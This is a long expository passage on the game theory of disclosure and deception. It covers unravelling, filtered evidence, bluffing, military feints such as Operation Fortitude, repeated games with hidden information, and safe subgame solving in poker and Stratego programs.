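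In the proof, the salesman can always reveal everything, so whatever he does report must leave the buyer with an estimate of quality at least as high as full disclosure would. But a buyer who uses Bayes' rule and knows the salesman's strategy is right on average, so if her estimates are never too low, they can't be too high either. She therefore learns everything in the data that matters to her decision. Milgrom notes that Sanford Grossman had given essentially the same argument in 1980.

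In equilibrium the buyer assumes that anything the salesman withholds is as bad as it could be. If he says that a car does at least 30 miles to the gallon, she concludes that it does exactly 30, because he would have said so if it did more.

### Silence that may be innocent

The argument assumes that the buyer knows what information the salesman has. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asks why company managers withhold information they could reveal without changing what the company will earn. According to Smith, Dye's explanation is that a manager may have no information and be unable to prove that he has none.

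Suppose that a quarter of the students come from schools that don't give grades. They are as able as everyone else, but they can't prove that they have no grades. Students with poor grades can now hide among them by staying silent, and in equilibrium everyone with a grade below 2.67 does so. Half of the silent students then have no grades but would average 3.0 if graded, and the other half have grades that average 2.33. Together they average 2.67, so a student with exactly that grade doesn't care whether she discloses it.

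If the share of students without grades is p, applying Smith's condition to evenly spread grades gives:

lowest grade disclosed = 2 + 2 × √p / (1 + √p)

| Students with no grades to show | Lowest grade disclosed | Share of students with grades who hide them | Share of silent students who have no grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 0% | – |
| 1% | 2.18 | 9% | 10% |
| 4% | 2.33 | 17% | 20% |
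| 25% | 2.67 | 33% | 50% |

When even a few people have an innocent reason for silence, many others can use silence to conceal bad news. If 1 percent of students have no grades, 9 percent of the others can withhold theirs without being identified. Silence is still bad news in every row, since the lowest grade disclosed is always below the overall average of 3.0.

Unravelling also stops if disclosure is costly. If proving a grade costs a student as much as losing 0.2 grade points, everyone below 2.4 stays silent. The silent students average 2.2, which is also what a student with 2.4 would have left after the cost of disclosure.

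Smith suggests that the cost of disclosure is the more likely reason for silence when a company clearly has the information, as when it blacks out parts of a contract that rivals might read. Dye's explanation fits a drug company whose trial may not have produced a result yet. Neither explains why managers often volunteer bad news. Smith's suggested reasons include wanting to seem forthcoming and fearing lawsuits.

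### Listeners who trust silence too much

Unravelling also depends on receivers being suspicious enough of silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game in which senders could disclose private information to receivers or withhold it. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, but many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

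The senders had good reason to keep quiet. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to respond, and on average their expectations were accurate. If they had disclosed everything, as the theory predicts, those with bad news would have lost the benefit of the receivers' mistake.

Cursed equilibrium, from the section on offers and prices, shows how such a mistake can sustain itself. Suppose every student has a grade, but employers only half allow for the fact that students with low grades are the ones who hide them. They estimate a silent student's grade by averaging the correct estimate with the overall mean of 3.0. In equilibrium, employers treat silence as a grade of 2.67, and all students with grades below that stay silent, though their average is 2.33.

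The students who have grades behave exactly as they did when a quarter of students had none to show. Someone who saw only the disclosed grades therefore couldn't tell whether silent students often had no grades to show or employers were too trusting. An experimenter can tell, because she also sees the grades that students withhold.

People may also be less sceptical when scepticism would be unpleasant. In *Motivated Skepticism*, Hagenbach and Saucet varied whether the hidden fact concerned the receivers themselves and whether a sceptical reading would be welcome. Receivers were less sceptical when the sceptical reading was unflattering to them.

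### Three heads out of ten

A speaker can also mislead with facts that are all true and easy to check. LessWrong's *Filtered Evidence* defines the term as evidence selected because it supports or opposes a hypothesis. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007) gives the example of a clever arguer hired to sell a box that may contain a diamond. The arguer points out that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds than on empty ones. But if there are enough signs to choose from, he can find some favourable ones on any box.

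Yudkowsky's simpler example is a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with both biases equally likely. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. The right inference about the coin's bias depends on how the speaker chose which flips to report.

If the speaker had decided to report those three positions before flipping, the report is as informative as seeing those flips yourself. Each head has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of the heads-heavy coin, so the odds are 8 to 1. If the speaker instead names every head, the other seven flips must have been tails. Each tail halves the odds, leaving them at 1 to 16. *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* (Davis, 2019) works out both cases.

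Now suppose the speaker wants people to think the coin is heads-heavy, and names three heads at random whenever there are at least three. The heads-heavy coin produces at least three heads in 99.7 percent of cases and the tails-heavy coin in 70.1 percent, so the likelihood ratio is only 1.4. The listener learns little more than that there were at least three heads.

| How the speaker chose the flips | Odds that the coin is heads-heavy | Probability |
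|---|---|---|
| Fixed the positions beforehand | 8 to 1 | 0.89 |
| Names any three heads, if there are at least three | 1.4 to 1 | 0.59 |
| Names the first three heads | 1 to 8 | 0.11 |
| Names every head | 1 to 16 | 0.06 |

The listener gets the same message in every row, as with the four Monty Hall hosts. If she isn't sure how the speaker chose, she can again average the likelihoods. Suppose she thinks he is equally likely to have named every head or to have picked three positions at random before flipping. The odds are then about 1.05 to 1, so the report is almost no evidence, although it would be strong evidence if she knew which rule he had followed.

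Davis emphasises how badly a listener can go wrong by misjudging the speaker. A coin that lands heads 99 percent of the time will produce about 100 tails in 10,000 flips. If the speaker reports only three of those tails, a listener who thinks the flips were picked impartially could put the odds at nearly a million to one that the coin lands tails, not heads, 99 percent of the time.

Comparing several people's reports can expose a speaker who selects facts differently from everyone else. The comparison doesn't help if they all leave out the same facts, for example because their community punishes anyone who mentions them. Davis suggests that speakers who can't report everything should at least say how they choose what to include, since a listener who knows this can correct for it.

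Another remedy is to hear from someone with the opposite motive. If one speaker names every head and another names every tail, the listener learns all ten flips. Yudkowsky notes that courts work on this theory, since either the prosecution or the defence has a reason to present each piece of evidence. The remedy works less well for questions with more than two sides.

People also shouldn't dismiss every argument from a biased source. Someone who already knows the best arguments for her own view has no reason to infer new ones when she hears the other side. Likewise, a listener who had seen the other seven flips herself should count the three reported heads in full, however the speaker chose them.

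### When a weak argument backfires

Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time to hear only some of the salesman's facts. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports the most favourable facts, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst one he reported.

For example, suppose that a product has ten test scores, each equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, and that the salesman shows the buyer 95, 90 and 80. If he picked them at random, she should expect the other seven to average 50 and all ten to average 61.5. If they are his best three, the others lie between 0 and 80, so she should expect those to average 40 and all ten to average 54.5. The same three facts are less impressive when the speaker had more to choose from. If these were the best three of 50 scores, the expected overall average would be only about 43.

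A weak enough fact can therefore count against the speaker's own case. Psychologists call this the weak evidence effect. If a prosecutor's whole case is one witness with circumstantial evidence, jurors may conclude that no stronger evidence exists and become more confident that the defendant is innocent.

Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, tested this explanation with a game they call the Stick Contest. A judge must decide whether five hidden sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long, have an average length of more than 5 inches. Two contestants can see all the sticks, and each may show the judge one of them. The judge knows that one contestant earns a reward if the judge decides that the average is more than 5 inches, and the other if the judge decides that it is less.

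Suppose that all lengths from 1 to 9 inches are equally likely and the contestant who wants "longer" shows a 6-inch stick. Taken at face value, this raises the expected average of the five sticks from 5 inches to 5.2. But if it is the longest stick she has, the other four lie between 1 and 6 inches and average 3.5, so the expected average falls to 4. By the same calculation, showing any stick shorter than about 7.7 inches would hurt her case.

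Barnett and colleagues first showed 723 participants an example set of sticks and asked which one each contestant would show. About two-thirds expected a contestant to show the strongest evidence. The participants then acted as judges and answered on a scale from 0 to 100, with 50 as neutral.

A weak stick, only an inch from the midpoint, moved the average judgement to 34.7, away from the contestant's side, among people who had expected the strongest evidence. It had no effect on those who had expected something weaker, whose average was 50.1.

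A rival explanation is that people compare every argument with the same fixed standard and count anything below it as negative. That would also make weak evidence backfire, but it wouldn't explain why the effect depends on what people expect the speaker to show. Barnett and colleagues' model, in which judges reason about a speaker who is trying to persuade them, fitted the data best. Its lead was small compared with the uncertainty in the measure of fit, however, so the difference between the two groups of participants is clearer evidence for it.

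However, the researchers measured people's expectations rather than assigning them, so the groups may have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they thought about the task. All participants had also just put themselves in the contestants' place, which may have made them more suspicious. This could partly explain why most of them allowed for missing evidence when many of Jin and colleagues' receivers did not.

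A shrewder contestant might hold back her best stick to seem impartial. A judge who expected this wouldn't treat a weak stick as proof that she had nothing better. Some participants who expected weaker evidence may have reasoned this way.

### When the calculation is impossible

The coin example is easy to solve because ten flips have only 1,024 possible outcomes. In "Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard" (2020), Abram Demski objects that on other subjects a listener may be unable to work out what a report implies even if she can predict every word of it.

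Demski shows that no listener can meet all the conditions we would like her to meet when a speaker states mathematical claims one after another. Her probabilities should be ones that a computer could calculate, and they should obey the laws of probability. She should be sure that the speaker says only true things, and she should give some probability to every rule that a program could follow in listing claims.

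To see why, suppose that the speaker mechanically works through all possible proofs in arithmetic and announces each theorem as it turns up. This rule is so simple that the listener could follow it herself and predict the next announcement. After enough announcements, she will be almost certain that the speaker will keep following it. Because she trusts the speaker, she must give a high probability to every claim that the rule will produce, and a low probability to every claim whose negation it will produce.

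A computer that calculated her probabilities could therefore tell provable claims from refutable ones by checking whether each probability was above or below one-half. But logicians have proved that no program can always tell them apart.

Predicting the speaker's next statement takes only one more step of the rule, but interpreting what the speaker has already said may require knowing everything the speaker will ever say. A real listener therefore has to compromise, such as by ruling out some kinds of speaker in advance or accepting probabilities that aren't fully consistent. Demski's result doesn't determine how large the listener's mistakes will be, and it doesn't affect problems like the coin, where she can list all the possibilities.

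## Opponents who act to mislead

An enemy wants the observer to make the worst decision possible, unlike a department head who exaggerates but still wants her department to get roughly the right budget. A general who watches enemy troops move, or a poker player who watches an opponent bet, is in a zero-sum situation. How much the observer can gain from watching then depends on how much the enemy would lose by acting in a way that reveals nothing.

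### Why a free action is worth nothing

Suppose an enemy knows the state and acts, and the observer then makes a decision. The enemy's action has no direct effect on either side's payoff, and at least one action is available in every state. Let V be the observer's expected payoff from the best decision based on the prior alone.

The observer can always ignore the action and make that decision, so in equilibrium he expects at least V. The enemy can always take the same action in every state, so that the action is no evidence and no response to it gives the observer more than V on average. The enemy does at least that well in equilibrium, so the observer expects at most V. He therefore expects exactly V, and seeing the action is worth nothing to him. Hendricks and McAfee (2006), in *Feints*, attribute a similar result for free messages to work by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel in the 1980s.

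In one version of the Monty Hall problem, the host wants the contestant to lose and can choose whether to open a door and whether to offer a switch. The contestant can guarantee herself a 1/3 chance of winning by always keeping her first door, and the host can hold her to 1/3 by never opening a door or offering a switch, so her chance in equilibrium is exactly 1/3. Under the standard rules, she can win 2/3 of the time only because the host must open a door and offer the switch.

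In equilibrium, a free action by an enemy may change what an observer believes, but it can't lead him to a better decision than he would have made without it. For example, the mean host from the first section, who offers a switch only when the contestant's first door hides the car, is playing an equilibrium strategy. His offer proves that her first choice was right, but it doesn't help her, because she would have kept her door anyway.

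If the contestant could switch doors without the host offering, the host should keep every door shut. Showing her a goat would leave two doors, and at least one of them would have an even chance or better of hiding the car.

### What it costs to hide

Now suppose that the enemy's actions can cost it money, time or troops. In equilibrium, the enemy can't do better by changing to a plan that gives nothing away, such as taking the same action in every state. Under such a plan the observer would get at most V, and the enemy would bear the plan's cost. If we measure costs in the same units as the observer's payoff, it follows that:

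observer's gain from seeing the action + enemy's spending in equilibrium ≤ cost of the cheapest plan that gives nothing away

Martin Randall proposed an informal version of this rule in the comments on *Petrov Day Retrospective* (Ruby, 2022). Petrov Day commemorates a Soviet officer who correctly treated a warning of nuclear attack as a false alarm. The forum LessWrong marked it by giving members a button that would take down its home page. Members with the most karma, a score for past contributions, could press it first, and the karma required fell during the day. Nobody with more than 300 karma pressed it, and Ruby suggested, perhaps as a joke, that people with that much karma aren't the destructive kind.

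Randall objected that a hostile member with more karma could have waited to mislead everyone. Waiting took no effort, so the timing showed only that the culprit had at least 200 karma. Others could learn a little about when the culprit usually slept, since pressing the button at an unusual hour means staying up late or getting up early. But Randall argued that such an inference must be worth less than the effort of misleading people, or else the attacker would make that effort.

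An invented example shows how well this rule works. Raiders plan to attack one of two villages, each equally likely to be the target, and a garrison can guard only one. If the garrison guards the right village, it gains 10 points and the raiders lose 10. The raiders also lose c points if they camp near the village they don't plan to attack, but nothing if they camp near their target. If the garrison couldn't see the camp, it would gain 5 points on average. If the raiders always camped near the northern village, their camp would reveal nothing about their target, and camping there would lose them c/2 points on average.

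If c is 12, the raiders would lose more by misleading the garrison than the 10 they could save, so they camp near their target. The garrison guards that village and gains 5, which is within the limit of 6.

If c is 4, the raiders camp near the wrong village half the time, so the camp is no evidence of the target and the garrison gains nothing. Randall's rule allows a gain of almost 4, so it is correct here but loose. The raiders spend 2 on average, the full limit of c/2. Although the camp is uninformative, the garrison still has to guard the village near it 70 percent of the time. If the garrison ignored the camp, the raiders would have no reason to spend anything on misleading it, and the camp would become informative again.

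Another commenter, Dacyn, pointed out that whoever pressed the button may not have been an enemy. Someone who takes down a web page for fun has no reason to hide information, and even a few actors who don't try to mislead can make an action valuable to observe. Suppose c is 4 but only a fifth of raiders think about what the garrison will infer, while the rest just camp near their target. If the garrison guards the village near the camp, it will be right 80 percent of the time and gain 3. The gain disappears once half of the raiders are crafty.

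To mislead an observer, an opponent must also know what the observer is trying to learn. *Strategic Inference in Stackelberg Games* (Hu, Ralston and colleagues, 2025) models a leader who chooses a route partly to find out the intentions of an adversarial follower. The follower tracks a scaled version of the leader's path, and the scale reveals its intentions. The follower adds randomness to its choices to hide those intentions, but it doesn't know that the leader is choosing a route to expose them. The leader can therefore gain information that a fully informed follower would have tried to conceal.

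### What a bluffer gives away

A third commenter, Forged Invariant, objected that poker players learn from their opponents' bets, even though the bets are often meant to mislead. Randall replied that a bet costs money, while table talk is free and much harder to learn from. A small poker game shows how this works.

Ann and Ben are playing for a pot of 1. Ann's hand is equally likely to be strong or weak, and only she knows which. A strong hand beats Ben's and a weak one loses to it. She can bet 1 or check (bet nothing). If she checks, the better hand wins the pot. If she bets, Ben can fold and give her the pot, or call by putting in 1 himself, in which case the better hand wins the pot and both bets.

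Ann should bet every strong hand. If she never bet a weak hand, Ben would fold whenever she bet, and if she bet every weak hand, he would always call. The table shows her average winnings when Ben knows how often she bluffs and responds as well as he can.

| Share of weak hands Ann bets | Chance that she is strong if she bets | Ben's best response to a bet | Ann's average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
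| None | 1 | Fold | 0.5 |
| A quarter | 0.8 | Fold | 0.625 |
| Half | 2/3 | Either | 0.75 |
| Three quarters | 0.57 | Call | 0.625 |
| All | 0.5 | Call | 0.5 |

Ann does best by betting half of her weak hands. When she bets, she then has a strong hand with probability 2/3. If Ben calls, he wins 2 one time in three and loses 1 two times in three, so on average he breaks even, just as he would by folding. He has to call half the time, because otherwise Ann could do better by changing how often she bluffs.

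A check shows for certain that Ann is weak. She could avoid revealing this by always betting or always checking, but either would reduce her average winnings from 0.75 to 0.5, so she does better to reveal some of her information.

Larger bets reveal less about a player's hand. If Ann has to bet 4 instead of 1, she should bet four weak hands for every five strong ones, so a hand she bets has only a 5/9 probability of being strong. She can bluff more often because Ben risks more by calling, so it takes more bluffs to make calling every time profitable for him.

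John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern called this kind of behaviour inverted signalling in 1944. Hendricks and McAfee explain that weak players want to seem strong and strong players want to seem weak. In Spence's job market, by contrast, every worker wants to seem able.

### How much to reveal in a long contest

An enemy who uses private information now may reveal it, which makes it less useful later. In the 1960s, Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler worked out how an informed player should deal with this. *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2018) describes their model. Two players repeat the same zero-sum game indefinitely, and each cares about their long-run average payoff. The payoffs depend on a state that the informed player knows and the observer doesn't. Both players see each other's actions, but the observer doesn't see the payoffs during play.

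Let p be the observer's prior probability that the state is A rather than B. Let u(p) be the average payoff that the informed player could guarantee without ever using the information. Aumann and Maschler proved that the value of the repeated game, meaning the average payoff when both sides play as well as possible, is the concave envelope of u. This is the lowest curve that is never below u and never bends upwards. A string stretched tightly over the top of the graph of u against p would trace this curve.

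If the string touches the graph at the prior, the informed player should reveal nothing. If the string passes above the graph there, they should reveal just enough to move the observer's probability to one of the nearest points on either side where the string touches the graph. The informed player can do this by making some actions more likely in one state than in the other. Any set of posteriors is possible as long as they average to the prior.

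Renault gives three examples in which both states are equally likely, and two of them make good stories about smuggling.

**Revealing nothing.** Only one of two river crossings leads to a profitable market, and a smuggler knows which. Every night he chooses a crossing to use, and a customs officer chooses one to patrol. The smuggler earns 1 if he uses the profitable crossing while the officer is at the other, and nothing otherwise. The officer later learns which crossing he used, but not what he earned.

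If the smuggler crosses on only one night, he should use the profitable crossing. The officer can only guess which one it is, so the smuggler earns 1/2 on average. But if he uses it every night, the officer will patrol it from the second night on. The smuggler does better in the long run by tossing a coin every night to choose a crossing. Half of his trips then use the unprofitable crossing, and he earns 1/4 on average. Here u(p) = p(1 − p) is an arch, so the string touches it everywhere.

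Sometimes an informed player should reveal everything. A trader has a permit for one of two crossings, and the officer doesn't know which. The trader loses 1 if the officer catches him at the other crossing. If he tossed a coin every night to hide which permit he has, he would lose 1/4 on average. He should use the permitted crossing every night, because the officer will learn which one it is but can't use this against him. The graph of u(p) = −p(1 − p) is a valley, and the string stretched over it runs straight across the top at zero.

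**Reveal part.** In the remaining example, the informed player chooses between two rows and the observer between three columns. The table gives the informed player's payoffs.

| State and row | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| A, bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| B, top | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| B, bottom | 0 | 4 | 2 |

If the informed player reveals the state, the observer chooses middle in A and left in B, and loses nothing. If the informed player reveals nothing, the observer chooses right, where the gains and losses average out to zero.

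Suppose instead that the informed player chooses a row once and keeps to it, picking the top row with probability 3/4 in state A and 1/4 in state B. When the observer sees the top row, the probability of A rises to 3/4. He then loses 3 on average if he chooses left, 1 if he chooses middle, and 3/4 × 2 − 1/4 × 2 = 1 if he chooses right. The bottom row leaves him in the same position with the states reversed, so he loses at least 1 on average whatever he does. Right is unsafe because the row depends on the state, and he is still too unsure of the state to choose confidently between left and middle.

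| Example | Reveal nothing | Reveal everything | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profitable crossing | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Permit | −1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Three columns | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The informed player can't do better than the envelope because the observer's beliefs can't keep moving forever. Renault's proof shows that if the states start out equally likely, the observer's probability of A changes by at most 1/(2√T) per play on average over the first T plays. That is 5 percentage points per play over 100 plays and half a point per play over 10,000. Once the probability has almost settled at some value q, the informed player is using almost no hidden information and can earn little more than u(q) per play. Since the possible values of q average to the prior, the long-run average payoff can't exceed the envelope.

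The envelope is never below u, so the observer never does better against an enemy who knows the state than against one who ignores that knowledge. The observer may learn a great deal, as he does from the trader with the permit, but only when his learning doesn't hurt the enemy.

The theorem assumes that the informed player knows what the observer believes. *A 2-Person Game with Lack of Information on 1½ Sides* shows that if the informed player is unsure of this, the result no longer holds and the game may have no value. Bar Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025) study ways of scoring an endless game other than the long-run average. They find that the informed player can still guarantee the concave envelope, but the observer may be unable to stop the informed player from getting more.

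The observer may also be unable to see actions clearly. *Dynamic Deception* (2016) finds that an informed player is then tempted to exploit the information gradually until the advantage is gone, although the expected time until the truth is fully revealed is infinite.

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) use the same envelope for a different problem, in which someone designs an investigation and must report its result honestly. If a defendant is guilty with probability 0.3 and the judge convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 0.5, a prosecutor can secure convictions 60 percent of the time with a test that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones.

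### Normandy and the dummy army

The natural landing places for the Allied invasion of occupied France in June 1944 were Normandy and the Pas de Calais, which is closest to England. The Allies chose Normandy and tried to convince the Germans that they were coming to Calais. Hendricks and McAfee describe this deception, Operation Fortitude. The Allies invented an American army group under General George Patton, with plywood aircraft and inflatable tanks near Dover and rubber landing craft in the Thames estuary. They sent coded radio messages for the Germans to intercept, held real manoeuvres nearby, and dropped two bombs on Calais for every one on Normandy. Hendricks and McAfee also mention dummy paratroopers that played recorded gunfire.

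The German high command took the Normandy landings for a diversion and kept 19 divisions at Calais after the invasion began. If the Allies' plywood decoys and fake radio messages cost almost nothing, the zero-value result implies that the Germans should have done no worse than if they had ignored these signals.

Crawford (2003), in *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, explains such successes by allowing some players to be naive. In a simplified version, an attacker announces one of two targets, and the defender then guards one. The announcement does not itself affect the attacker's payoff. Naive attackers tell the truth, and naive defenders believe what they hear. Everyone else is rational and knows how common naive players are.

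Suppose that 20 percent of attackers and 60 percent of defenders are naive. Rational attackers always lie, because most defenders will believe them. Rational defenders expect the lie and guard the other target, so the attackers fool only the naive defenders.

If 60 percent of attackers are naive as well, rational defenders should believe the announcement, since it is true more often than not. Rational attackers then fool everyone. A rational defender is wrong 40 percent of the time but would do worse by ignoring what he hears.

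If only 20 percent of the players on each side are naive, rational attackers lie just often enough that half of all announcements are true. The announcements then give defenders no useful information, so naive defenders are right as often as rational ones. The rational defenders protect the naive ones, because attackers can no longer count on a lie being believed.

Operation Fortitude doesn't show which of these situations the Germans were in. Even a defender who makes no mistakes will sometimes guard the wrong place, and we remember the deceptions that worked. (The next section covers observers who are wrong about the enemy's strategy.)

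### Feints that use up troops

Hendricks and McAfee model feints that use up the attacker's resources, as when bombs dropped on Calais could not also be dropped on Normandy. The attacker divides a force between two sites. In the simplest version, only one of them matters to him. The defender receives a report of which site has the larger force, then divides an equal force of his own. The more unevenly the attacker divides his force, the more likely the report is to be right.

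If the defender ignored the report, the attacker would send all his troops to the real target, so the report would be worth using. If the defender trusted it completely, the attacker might send most of his troops to the wrong site. In equilibrium, a defender who dislikes risk learns something from the report and sends more than half of his force to the site it indicates.

The attacker's strategy depends on how accurate the report is. The table shows two extreme cases and the dividing line between them. Each side's total force is set to 1, and the attacker's lead is his force at the real target minus the defender's force there.

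| Report | What the attacker does | Defender's force at the reported site | Attacker's average lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost worthless | Sends nearly everything to the target and makes a tiny feint | About 1/2 | About 1/2 |
| Names each site with a probability equal to its share of the force | Many divisions are equally good | 1 | 0 |
| Almost perfect | Sends either everything or just under half to the target | About 3/4 | About 1/4 |

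The attacker does best when the report is almost worthless, but he does better with an almost perfect report than with a moderately accurate one. If the defender can reliably tell which force is larger, the attacker can produce a false report by sending just over half his troops to the wrong site. He can't do this every time, or the defender would do the opposite of what the report suggested.

Suppose the defender divides his force in proportion to the probability that each site is the real target. In the last row, he sends 3/4 of it to the reported site only if the report points to the real target three times in four. The attacker must therefore feint a quarter of the time.

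A defender who doesn't mind risk behaves differently when reports are accurate. The attacker feints so often that the report gives no evidence of the real target, yet the defender still has to respond to it, as the garrison did when the raiders could mislead it with little effort.

Hendricks and McAfee place Normandy among the cases where reports are poor and a small feint is enough. This fits the inflatable tanks better than the bombing, most of which was directed away from Normandy. The model also applies to business. In the 1870s, a group of oil producers made fake surveys to hide the route of their Tidewater pipeline from Standard Oil, which would have tried to block it. The pipeline opened in 1879 and took Standard Oil by surprise.

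### An enemy who tells the truth at first

The Allies also passed false information to people they knew were German agents. This works only if the enemy trusts its informant. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies how people earn such trust when others are unsure of their motives. They earn it by being reliable, and they sometimes benefit from exploiting it later.

Suppose a listener asks an informant two yes-or-no questions and thinks yes and no are equally likely for each. He gains 1 if he gets the first question right and loses 1 if he gets it wrong. On the second, he gains or loses 10. The informant may be a friend, who always tells the truth, or an enemy, who gains whatever the listener loses. The listener finds out whether the first answer was true before he asks the second question.

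Suppose the listener is 60 percent sure that the informant is a friend. An enemy who lies about the first question gains 1, but the listener then knows he is an enemy and ignores him. An enemy who tells the truth first loses 1, then gains 10 by lying about the second question. He therefore starts with the truth, as a friend would, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the accurate answer is no evidence that he is a friend. The listener is still 60 percent sure of the informant and should believe the second answer. The listener gains 1 from the first question and an average of 2 from the second, but loses heavily whenever the informant is an enemy.

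Now suppose the listener is only 40 percent sure that the informant is a friend. If enemies always told the truth at first, an accurate answer would leave him too suspicious to believe the later lie, and they would lose 1 for nothing. If they always lied at first, an accurate answer would prove that the informant was a friend, so an enemy could gain 9 overall by giving one. In equilibrium, an enemy tells the truth at first two-thirds of the time. An accurate answer is evidence of friendship only to the extent that an enemy would have lied, so here it has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and raises the probability of a friend from 40 to 50 percent.

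An opponent can also rebuild trust after exploiting it. In one policy in *Dynamic Persuasion* (2026), the sender reports bad news truthfully until trust reaches an upper threshold, then presents bad news as good until trust falls below a lower one, and then starts again. Between the two thresholds, the same level of trust may therefore come with honest reports or false ones.

Observers can exploit trust too. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) model a spy who may have a source of secret intelligence about a target. The target knows that the spy is an enemy but not whether he has the source. A spy who has the source waits before using the intelligence to seem ignorant, which encourages the target to act more openly on what it knows.

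## Acting when the model of the opponent may be wrong

The garrison, the poker player and the listener in the previous section all knew how often their opponents bluffed or lied, but real observers usually have to guess. Bayes' rule then gives the right answer only if the guess is right, and an opponent who knows what the observer assumes can behave differently.

### A coin that the holder can sell

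*Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) illustrates the danger of relying on a wrong model of the opponent with a small zero-sum game. A coin lands heads or tails, and only its holder sees the result. She can sell the coin, gaining 0.5 if it landed heads and losing 0.5 if it landed tails, or she can play it. If she plays it, her opponent guesses how it landed, and she wins 1 if he is wrong and loses 1 if he is right.

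Suppose the guesser assumes that the holder plays three-quarters of her heads and half of her tails. When she plays, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, so the coin is heads with probability 0.6 and he should guess heads every time. If his assumption is right, he gains 0.19 per coin. But if the holder knows that he always guesses heads, she will sell every heads for 0.5 and play every tails for 1, which earns her 0.75 per coin.

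He can protect himself by guessing heads a quarter of the time. On average, she then earns 3/4 − 1/4 = 0.5 by playing a heads and loses 0.5 by playing a tails. In both cases, selling would give her the same result. She averages zero whatever she does, so he doesn't need to know how she chooses.

How often he should guess heads depends on the sale prices, even though he never has to guess about a coin she has sold. If tails sold for 0.5 and heads for −0.5, he should guess heads three-quarters of the time.

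If he plays safely, he no longer profits from a holder who plays badly. The table shows his average payoff per coin.

| How often he guesses heads | If she plays as he assumes | If she responds as well as she can |
|---|---|---|
| Always | +0.19 | −0.75 |
| 5/8 of the time | +0.09 | −0.38 |
| Half the time | +0.06 | −0.25 |
| A quarter of the time | 0 | 0 |
| Never | −0.06 | −0.25 |

If he guesses heads more than a quarter of the time, he risks losing four times as much as he could gain. This is worthwhile only if he is more than 80 percent sure that she plays as he assumes and isn't exploiting him.

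### How poker programs protect themselves

Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10^161 decision points, far too many for a program to work out in full. Programs therefore start with a rough strategy for the whole game, called a blueprint. During play, they calculate a more detailed strategy for the subgame, which is the part of the game they have reached.

Unsafe subgame solving assumes that both players have followed the blueprint so far. The program uses Bayes' rule to estimate which hands the opponent is likely to hold, then finds the best strategy against those hands. This is how the guesser came to always guess heads.

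Safe subgame solving guarantees that the new strategy is no more exploitable than the blueprint. A strategy's exploitability is how much more an opponent who knows it could win than she would in equilibrium. The basic method, called resolving, gives the opponent an imaginary choice at the start of the subgame. She can play on or take a payment equal to the most she could have won with her hand against the blueprint. If the new strategy were weaker than the blueprint against some hand, she would play on with that hand. The program therefore has to defend against every hand she might hold, including those to which it assigns a low probability.

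Suppose the guesser's blueprint is to guess heads half the time, guess tails a quarter of the time, and give up the remaining quarter. Giving up pays the holder 1. Against this blueprint, she can win 0 on average by playing a heads and 0.5 by playing a tails, so these are the two payments. Resolving requires only that she can't win more than these amounts, so the program may keep the blueprint, even though giving up is never sensible.

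An earlier improvement, maxmargin solving, pushes her winnings as far below both payments as possible, so he guesses heads 5/8 of the time. Brown and Sandholm's own method also accounts for what she could have earned elsewhere. Since she could have sold heads for 0.5, he can let her win up to 0.5 when she plays it, and focus on defending against tails. With these numbers, he guesses heads half the time.

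If the payments equaled what she would win when both sides play optimally, 0.5 for heads and −0.5 for tails, the only strategy within both limits would be to guess heads a quarter of the time. A program doesn't know these values but can estimate them, so its strategy is only as safe as its estimates are accurate.

Brown and Sandholm tested these methods on simplified poker games. The table shows exploitability in one of those games, in thousandths of a big blind (a forced bet) per hand. The blueprints sorted similar hands into 200, 2,000 or 30,000 groups, so the one with 30,000 is the most detailed.

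| Method | 200 groups | 2,000 groups | 30,000 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint alone | 284 | 165 | 41 |
| Unsafe solving | 66 | 38 | 397 |
| Resolving | 180 | 102 | 23 |
| Best method using estimates | 49 | 37 | 9 |

Unsafe solving greatly improved the two rougher blueprints, but it made the best one almost ten times as exploitable. Because unsafe solving usually works well, someone relying on it would have had little warning of this failure. Brown and Sandholm's techniques were a key part of Libratus, the first program to beat top professionals at this form of poker.

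### What newer programs assume

In the board game Stratego, each player hides the identities of 40 pieces, which can be arranged in more than 10^33 ways. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a program that guesses the hidden pieces using a network trained on games the program played against itself. In effect, Ataraxos interprets every opponent's moves as if a copy of itself had made them.

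This assumption about the opponent is fixed, like the guesser's, but Ataraxos limits how much it relies on the assumption. Before each move, it samples possible arrangements of the hidden pieces and plays out the game from each. It then adjusts its original strategy by a single step, with a penalty for moving far from the original.

Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history. He knew that it wouldn't adapt to him, and he had three weeks to look for weaknesses. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1. A program can evidently beat an expert without learning anything specific to him, though 20 games can't rule out that someone could exploit it.

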